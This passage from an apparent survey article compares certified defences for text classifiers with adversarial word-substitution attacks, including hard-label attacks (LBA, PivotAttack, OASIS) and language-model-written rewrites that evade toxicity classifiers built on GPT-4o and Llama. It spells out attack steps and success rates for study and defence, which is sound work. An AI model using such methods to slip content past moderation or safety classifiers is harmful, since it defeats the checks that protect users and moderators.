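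Larger sets make the vote more stable but lower clean accuracy. With 20 words per set, the convolutional network had a clean accuracy of 88.5% but a certified accuracy of only 65.6%, because the sets overlapped too little. With 1,000 words, the vote was very stable, but the random copies lost much of the original review, and clean accuracy was 67.5% and certified accuracy 65.1%.

### Limiting the slope, then the curvature

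More recent work limits how sensitive the classifier is to its input. Bouri and Saoud (2025), in *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP*, introduce the Growth Bound Matrix, or GBM. Its entry M_ij is an upper limit, over all possible inputs, on how steeply output i can change with input number j. If a swap changes input number j by δ_j, then

|F_i(x′) − F_i(x)| ≤ Σ_j M_ij |δ_j|

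The researchers derive M for convolutional networks, LSTMs and S4, a newer kind of sequence model, and add the sum of its entries to the training loss. In June 2026, Bouri, Erradi and Saoud (2026), in *S-GBT*, added the Smooth Growth Bound Tensor, which limits the second derivatives, meaning how quickly the slope itself can change. It covers LSTMs and convolutional networks. Their limit on the change in output is

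Σ_j M_ij |δ_j| + ½ Σ_j Σ_k T_ijk |δ_j| |δ_k|

They describe this as giving tighter certificates, but the first term is already a valid limit by itself, and adding a second term that is never negative cannot tighten it. Any benefit must come from the extra penalty's effect on the classifier during training.

The table shows accuracy on IMDB after each kind of training. The LSTM reads each review in both directions.

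| Classifier and attack | Normal | IBP | Matrix | Matrix and tensor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network, no attack | 89.7% | 81.7% | 90.2% | 79.4% |
| Convolutional network, PWWS | 0.6% | 75.9% | 76.3% | 80.3% |
| Convolutional network, genetic attack | 2.6% | 76.0% | 76.6% | 83.0% |
| Convolutional network, PSO | 1.4% | 75.9% | 84.3% | 92.3% |
| LSTM, no attack | 89.1% | 77.6% | 89.6% | 88.4% |
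| LSTM, PWWS | 0.2% | 67.5% | 76.8% | 86.1% |
| LSTM, genetic attack | 1.6% | 67.8% | 77.8% | 85.6% |
| LSTM, PSO | 0.3% | 67.6% | 84.3% | 92.4% |

The matrix does not reduce clean accuracy. Adding the tensor lowers clean accuracy by about ten points for the convolutional network compared with normal training, but by less than one point for the LSTM.

These figures are accuracies under three attacks, not certified accuracies. They are upper bounds on robust accuracy, since a better attack could lower them. A certified accuracy is the share of reviews for which the limit on the output proves that the label can't change. Bouri and Saoud report "84.3% certified robust accuracy", 16.7 points ahead of IBP, but those numbers are the LSTM's results under the PSO attack.

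The last column also uses a different denominator for the attacks. Bouri and colleagues attacked 1,000 reviews that the classifier had labelled correctly, so the convolutional network can score 92.3% under attack despite a clean accuracy of 79.4%. As a share of all reviews, its three results would be about 64%, 66% and 73%, and the LSTM's about 76%, 76% and 82%. The other columns match the 2025 paper, which describes attacking randomly chosen reviews and doesn't mention leaving out the mislabelled ones. If it included them, the tensor made both classifiers slightly or considerably less accurate under every attack.

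### Outside the list

A certificate covers only the swaps on its list. Bouri and Saoud's comparison of BERT defences reports 9.5% accuracy for SAFER under TextFooler, while Ye and colleagues certified 87.35%. Both figures can be correct, because TextFooler chooses from a larger set of words. Bouri and Saoud may also have tested SAFER differently, for example without the vote.

The list also excludes misspellings. Jia and colleagues say that IBP could handle them in principle, but each word would have many more variants and the ranges would be wider. They leave insertions and deletions to future work, and both growth-bound methods assume a fixed number of words. None of these guarantees therefore covers a trigger phrase, an added "love" or a paraphrase.

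Certified training might even make some of these attacks easier. Jia and colleagues noticed that a classifier can be certified by relying on words the attacker isn't allowed to change. To prevent this, they deleted every word missing from the synonym vectors' vocabulary. But 24,389 of the words they kept, nearly half, have no synonyms on the list. A classifier that relies on those words is safe from synonym swaps but still vulnerable to misspellings.

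Some guarantees don't need a list. *Assessing Robustness of Text Classification through Maximal Safe Radius Computation* (2020) proves for certain texts that replacing any one word with any other word leaves the label unchanged. Wang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *CluCERT*, limit the number of changed words instead. Their method, which they designed for large language models, keeps s of a text's n words at random, replaces the others with similar words and takes a vote. If an attacker changes d words, the share of copies that keep at least one of them is

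Δ = 1 − C(n − d, s) / C(n, s)

where C(n, s) is the number of ways to choose s words from n. Keeping 5 words out of 20, two changed words would reach 45% of the copies and three would reach 60%. In the worst case, even a 95% vote for one of two labels would then guarantee safety against only two changes. Wang and colleagues also let a language model cut each text down to its most important words first, and the guarantee applies to the shortened text. An attacker who edits the full text might change which words survive the cut.

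### Does the list keep the sentiment?

Jia and colleagues allow each word up to eight substitutes, drawn from its neighbours among the counter-fitted vectors, and use a language model to remove swaps that make the text too improbable. They relied on Alzantot and colleagues' finding that people still saw the original sentiment after a genetic attack had changed the text, and did not test their own swaps on readers. But the genetic attack changed at most 20% of the words, while the certificate covers even versions in which every word with a synonym has changed. Morris and colleagues' readers also judged the genetic attack's rewrites much less favourably than Alzantot's did.

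The appendix to Jia and colleagues' paper contains randomly chosen rewrites that misled the normally trained network. In one, "some of the worst writing and directing of the entire year" became "some of the toughest writing", and a list of "really bad" Christmas films became a list of "really wicked" ones. In a favourable review, "incredible" became "unthinkable". The reviews are long enough that most readers would probably still see the original opinion, but in a 20-word snippet, changing "worst" to "toughest" could remove the only criticism.

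When a swap does change the opinion in a review, the certificate guarantees an error, such as the classifier still predicting "negative" for a text that is no longer negative. Contrast sets test for this failure to change the prediction. Such swaps also make certified accuracy harder to achieve, because a classifier that correctly changes its prediction can't be certified on that review.

### Certificates for toxic comments

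Pruksachatkun, Krishna and colleagues (*Does Robustness Improve Fairness?*, 2021) used both IBP and SAFER on Jigsaw's Civil Comments data, mainly to test whether this made the classifiers treat demographic groups more equally. IBP gave a convolutional network a certified accuracy of 93.4%, but its AUC fell from 0.957 to 0.913. BERT's certified accuracy was 96.7% with SAFER's training and 95.0% without it, and its AUC hardly changed.

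Comparable certificates exist for toxic comments, but the high figures are much less impressive than they would be on IMDB, because only about 8% of these comments are toxic. A program that always answers "non-toxic" would have a certified accuracy of about 92%, since its answer never changes. If the test comments had the same balance and every harmless one were certified, IBP's 93.4% would mean that less than a fifth of the toxic comments were certified, and SAFER's 96.7% would mean about three-fifths were. The real shares could be higher, but Pruksachatkun and colleagues report only overall figures.

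The fairness results suggest that the IBP classifier may rarely label comments toxic. The differences between groups in false positive rates shrank from a total of 0.197 to 0.005, as they would if the classifier almost never used the label. Certified accuracy on toxic comments alone would be more useful to a moderator, though it still wouldn't cover misspellings such as "idiiot".

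## Large language models as the classifiers under attack

The networks that Jia and colleagues certified, like nearly all earlier classifiers, were trained on thousands of labelled reviews. A large language model can classify reviews without this training. A developer writes an instruction such as "Is this review positive or negative? Answer in one word", adds the review, and uses a short program to turn the model's reply into a label. *From Insight to Exploit* calls such a system a zero-shot classifier. Because it relies on what the model learned from general text, switching from film reviews to toxic comments takes only a new instruction.

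How well this works depends on the model. In the same paper, GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B, two large models from 2024, recognised all 100 severely toxic comments in a sample, while Llama-2-13B, an older and smaller model, recognised 27.

When a large language model labels a text "negative", its reply contains no confidence score, and according to *LBA*, most commercial interfaces don't provide one. TextFooler and similar attacks need that score to find the synonym that lowers the model's confidence the most. Anyone can download LLaMA 2 and compute its scores, so researchers who withhold them from an attack are using the model as a stand-in for a closed service.

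### Working back from the wrong label

Most hard-label attacks start with a text that the classifier already mislabels and work back toward the original. The program creates this text by replacing randomly chosen words with random synonyms until the label changes. It then restores as many of the original words as it can without the label changing back. The result is usually still clumsy, so the program uses its remaining queries to look for better synonyms.

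Many of these attacks settle on a replacement for one word and then move on to the next. *LBA*, from July 2026, argues that this misses good combinations, and its own method keeps returning to the same words:

1. Pick one of the words that the first rewrite changed and give it a random synonym.
2. Estimate how promising the new version is, without querying the target.
3. Decide at random whether to submit it, with better odds for more promising versions.
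4. If it gets the wrong label, try to restore more of the original words, and update the estimates.

The estimate for a version x′ is

π(x′) = A(x′) · Q(x′)

A grows exponentially with the number of times a change at that position has coincided with a wrong label so far, so a position with three such changes gets e², or about 7.4, times the weight of a position with one. Q measures quality. Half of it depends on how few words differ from the original, a quarter on the semantic similarity score, and the rest on grammar and perplexity.

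Suppose the current version has an estimate of 0.10 and the new one 0.06. The ratio is 0.6, so in the simplest setting the program submits the new version 60% of the time. The full formula also includes a correction for similarity, which is usually close to 1. Rejected versions use no queries, and occasionally accepting a worse version helps the search escape dead ends, as it did for R&R.

The search still depends on its random start, because it only changes words that the first rewrite changed. The printed formula for perplexity also appears to be backwards, since it gives clumsier text a better score. The code probably uses the correct version, because the rewrites became more fluent when the researchers gave grammar and perplexity more weight.

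### What a budget of 50 queries buys

The researchers took 500 texts each from MR, IMDB, Yelp and AG News, a collection of news stories. They set three query budgets for each dataset, based on how many queries TextFooler typically needs. The table shows the smallest and largest budgets for attacks on BERT.

| Dataset and budget | TextFooler: success | TextFooler: words changed | Hard-label attacks: success | Words changed, best rival | Words changed, LBA |
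|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR, 50 queries | 14% | 11.4% | 91% | 21.6% | 14.0% |
| MR, 150 queries | 73% | 14.9% | 95% | 14.4% | 12.1% |
| IMDB, 400 queries | 40% | 3.1% | 87% | 14.1% | 4.2% |
| IMDB, 1,000 queries | 75% | 5.4% | 93% | 8.8% | 3.7% |

The hard-label attacks all have the same success rate because they start with the same random step, and an attack succeeds only if that step changes the label. LBA improves the rewrites without raising the success rate. On IMDB with 400 queries, it changed about nine words per review, while the best competing attack changed about 30.

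Attacks with less information succeeded more often than TextFooler because TextFooler uses many of its queries to rank words before it changes any, while the random-start attack can keep replacing words until the classifier's label changes. TextFooler's low perturbation rates at small query budgets also understate how much it usually has to change a text, because it finished only the easiest texts within those budgets.

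Ten volunteers labelled 50 of LBA's middle-budget rewrites from each of two datasets, MR and IMDB. They gave the original label to 70.4% of the MR rewrites and 90.6% of the IMDB rewrites, slightly more than for any of the four rival attacks. The GPT-4o judge's figures were close to these, at 66% on MR and 92% on IMDB. Multiplying the volunteers' figures by the attack's success rates gives valid success rates of about 66% on MR and 80% on IMDB. The samples are small, and the true rates could be somewhat higher because there is no figure for how often the volunteers misread unaltered texts.

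### BERT beside the language models

The researchers also attacked three language models on MR and Yelp with the smallest budgets, 50 and 200 queries. Vicuna is another chat model built on LLaMA 2, and both have 7 billion parameters.

| Classifier | MR: success | MR: words changed by LBA | Yelp: success | Yelp: words changed by LBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, trained on the task | 91% | 14.0% | 97% | 8.2% |
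| LLaMA 2 | 90% | 14.9% | 63% | 12.9% |
| Vicuna | 97% | 11.4% | 75% | 9.8% |
| GPT-4o | 72% | 19.8% | 51% | 22.3% |

On short snippets, LLaMA 2 and Vicuna were about as easy to fool as BERT. On Yelp, all three language models did better than BERT. Long reviews usually express the same opinion in several ways, and the language models may make better use of that repetition.

GPT-4o was the hardest target on both datasets, but some of the answers counted as errors may have been correct. LBA changed about 34 of the 152 words in an average Yelp review. The rewrites' average similarity score was 0.77, compared with 0.93 for those that misled BERT. Neither the volunteers nor the GPT-4o judge checked any rewrites used against the language models, and such extensive changes probably made the original label wrong more often than the changes used against BERT did.

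The paper also gives the target's full name as "GPT-4o-mini-tts-2025-03-20". The letters "tts" normally stand for text-to-speech, and a speech model would be a strange choice of classifier, so it isn't clear which version the researchers attacked.

LBA's examples are also easier to notice than the paper suggests. In a restaurant review that misled LLaMA 2, "top notch" service became "top buttocks". The review is still clearly favourable, so this is a valid adversarial example, but few readers would miss the change.

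### Words that hold the label in place

Liang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *PivotAttack*, start from the original text instead. They look for a small "pivot set" of words that keeps the label stable while the other words change. For a set S, they estimate

p(S) = the share of altered versions that keep the label when S stays intact

by replacing other words at random with the unknown token. In a snippet about "one great character interaction", keeping "great" preserved the label most often, but not often enough. Keeping "great" and "character" together passed the threshold, so the attack tried synonyms for those two.

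Estimating p(S) precisely for every possible set would take too many queries, so the program treats each set like a slot machine and each query as one pull. It keeps a range of plausible p(S) values for each set and uses most of its queries where the ranges overlap, because more queries there could change which set looks best.

A word can be sufficient to preserve a label without being necessary. If a review calls a film both "great" and "wonderful", either word alone may preserve the label, in which case replacing only one won't change it. This may be why the pivot set adds only a little to the attack's success rate. When Liang and colleagues chose the set at random, the success rate against an LSTM fell from 50.6% to 46.0% on MR and from 16.8% to 13.7% on Yelp.

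The pivot words are often the ones that express the opinion. In "It's hard to resist his enthusiasm", the attack picks "hard" and "resist". The researchers say that changing these words destroys the positive sentiment, in which case the new label would be correct. They asked ten people whether the chosen words made sense, but not whether the rewrites kept their labels.

### A fixed chain of attacks

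*OASIS* (Chen, Xiao and Liang, 2026) combines existing hard-label attacks by running them in sequence. Two attacks that each fool a classifier on 40% of texts may succeed on different texts, so running both can fool it on more of them. Each attack in the chain starts again from the original text and uses the remaining queries. Chen and colleagues searched a pool of seven attacks for the best ordered chain of three, using 100 MR snippets and BERT, and then reused that chain throughout.

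They used a genetic algorithm because they considered testing every chain impractical. But there are only 7 × 6 × 5 = 210 chains, and their settings (30 chains per generation for ten generations, plus the starting group) allow up to 330 evaluations, so testing every chain might have required fewer evaluations.

On the sentiment datasets SST-2 and Yelp, the chain beat the best competing attack by only 0.4 to 2.9 percentage points against DistilBERT and the language model Qwen2.5. One of the paper's accepted rewrites begins "coldly are now two signs that", where "coldly" presumably replaced "there". It passed a similarity threshold of 0.9, and Chen and colleagues do not report having readers check the rewrites.

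The table shows success rates for both methods. PivotAttack had 100 queries per text and OASIS had 1,000.

| Classifier | PivotAttack, MR | PivotAttack, SST-2 | PivotAttack, Yelp | OASIS, SST-2 | OASIS, Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 47.5% | 30.6% | 9.7% | – | – |
| DistilBERT | 33.5% | 32.4% | 8.6% | 44.8% | 75.1% |
| Gemma 3, zero-shot | 62.2% | 54.6% | 39.8% | – | – |
| Qwen2.5, zero-shot | 44.1% | 52.6% | 16.1% | 48.7% | 40.1% |
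| Qwen2.5, trained on the task | 32.1% | 29.6% | 3.9% | 42.0% | 64.2% |

With 100 queries each, PivotAttack fooled BERT on 47.5% of MR snippets and LBA fooled it on 94%. Most of the difference probably comes from how many words each attack may change. PivotAttack skips rewrites that change too many words, and it changed 5.9% of words on average, while LBA changed 12.4%.

In PivotAttack's tests, Qwen2.5 was much harder to fool after training on the task, and zero-shot Gemma 3 was easier to fool than BERT on all three datasets. This suggests that training on labelled reviews matters more for robustness than using a newer, more general model. However, OASIS fooled the trained Qwen2.5 more often than the zero-shot version on Yelp. A limit of 100 queries allows less than one query per word in a review of more than 100 words, so the trained model's 3.9% attack success rate may mostly reflect an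 attack that ran out of queries.

### Language models that write the attack

*From Insight to Exploit* also uses a language model for the rewriting. A single model, in four roles, explains why the target gave its label, writes an instruction that deals with those reasons, rewrites the text, and rates the similarity of the two versions from 1 to 10. It gets up to eight rounds of feedback. A simpler version skips the explanation and repeats a fixed instruction. With GPT-4o, the full version cost about 7 cents per text and the simpler one 1.5 cents.

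The researchers attacked about 100 toxic Wikipedia comments and 100 hateful or offensive tweets, along with spam and false news, but no reviews. For comparison, they ran PromptAttack, an earlier method in which a language model adds typos, swaps synonyms or paraphrases without analyzing the target's reasons.

| Attack | Toxic comments: Llama-3-70B | Toxic comments: GPT-4o | Tweets: Llama-3-70B | Tweets: GPT-4o |
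|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tailored instructions | 86% | 75% | 99% | 97% |
| Fixed instructions | 60% | 75% | 90% | 92% |
| PromptAttack | 0% | 0% | 1% | 0% |

PromptAttack's failure suggests that these models handle minor noise well. The high success rates are harder to interpret, because the attack's instructions are often to detoxify the text. For one tweet that rated a woman out of ten and called her a crude name, the instruction was to make the text respectful and "non-objectifying". The new version said "this person is a 6". For an angry comment full of swearing, the instruction was to remove any aggressive or derogatory language. The rewrite included "You are contributing to the problem, and I hope you realize that." Many readers would call that civil, and if they are right, GPT-4o was correct to label it non-toxic.

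The researchers acknowledge that their rewrites often seemed less aggressive, but they don't report how many people would still find them toxic. Two other results are also consistent with the rewrites having removed the hateful content. All of the successful tweet rewrites got past a separate hate-speech classifier, and when the researchers defended the targets by paraphrasing the comments first, the targets labelled only 1% to 8% of the rewritten comments toxic again.

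The similarity ratings don't show whether a rewritten insult is still insulting, because a polite version can keep most of the content. Llama-3-70B rated its own tweet rewrites 7.7 out of 10 for similarity on average, but their average cosine similarity to the originals was only 0.10. The researchers distrust the cosine measure.

### Does a bigger model help?

GPT-4o differs from BERT in size, design and training, so comparing them can't show the effect of size alone. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024) compared models of different sizes within the same family. The 2025 version covers ten Pythia models, from 7.6 million to about 12 billion parameters, and several sizes of Qwen2.5. The researchers trained each model as a classifier on 20,000 labelled texts.

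The main attack is white-box. It adds ten tokens to the end of each text and uses gradients to choose them, much like the search for universal triggers, but it finds a separate string for each text. On IMDB, the attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model but less than 20% of the time against the largest. Accuracy on unaltered reviews was a poor predictor of this gap, since even the smallest model labelled at least 86% of them correctly.

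Larger models weren't reliably more robust on other tasks. In spam classification, the attack succeeded more often against a Pythia model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million. In a task that compared the lengths of two words, size made no clear difference. Larger Qwen2.5 models were somewhat more robust on IMDB but not on spam.

Adversarial training helped models of every size. In each round, Howe and colleagues attacked the current model to produce 200 new examples, added them to a pool, and trained on a mixture of attacked and ordinary texts. On several tasks, the attack success rate fell from above 90% to below 20% within five rounds, and further training brought it below 5%. Larger models needed fewer rounds but more computation in total, because each round required more.

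This is a far better result than Pruthi and colleagues got by retraining BERT on misspellings, even though they too repeated the attack after each round. One likely reason is that a string at the end of a text is easier to learn to ignore. Howe and colleagues tested this by moving the string in the spam task. The larger models kept most of their protection when the string appeared 90% of the way through the text, but no model was reliably protected when it appeared at the start.

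The researchers also compared what each side has to spend. Let D be the computation used for adversarial training and C the computation an attacker needs to succeed 2% of the time. On the spam task, C grew roughly as

C ∝ D^s

with s below 1 for every model size. If s were 0.8 (an invented value), doubling D would raise C by a factor of only 2^0.8, or about 1.74, so the attacker could keep up by spending less than twice as much. Larger models shifted the balance towards the defender. Howe and colleagues think that defence could eventually become cheaper than attack if this continues, but that is an extrapolation well beyond the models they tested.

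### The age of the models

LLaMA 2, Vicuna and Pythia date from 2023; GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 from 2024; and Gemma 3 from 2025. By October 2026, all of them were well behind the leading models. Even OASIS, which appeared in August 2026, used only one large language model, Qwen2.5. None of these papers includes results for current models, though such results may exist elsewhere.

The older results don't support a confident guess about current models. GPT-4o resisted LBA better than LLaMA 2 did, which might mean that newer models are harder to attack, but Howe and colleagues' spam results show that a more capable model can also be easier to attack. Tests of current models on the usual benchmarks would also have the same memory problem as the edited IMDB reviews. LBA changes only about 4% of the words in an IMDB review, so a model that recognised the original could look more robust than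 it would be on a review it hadn't seen.
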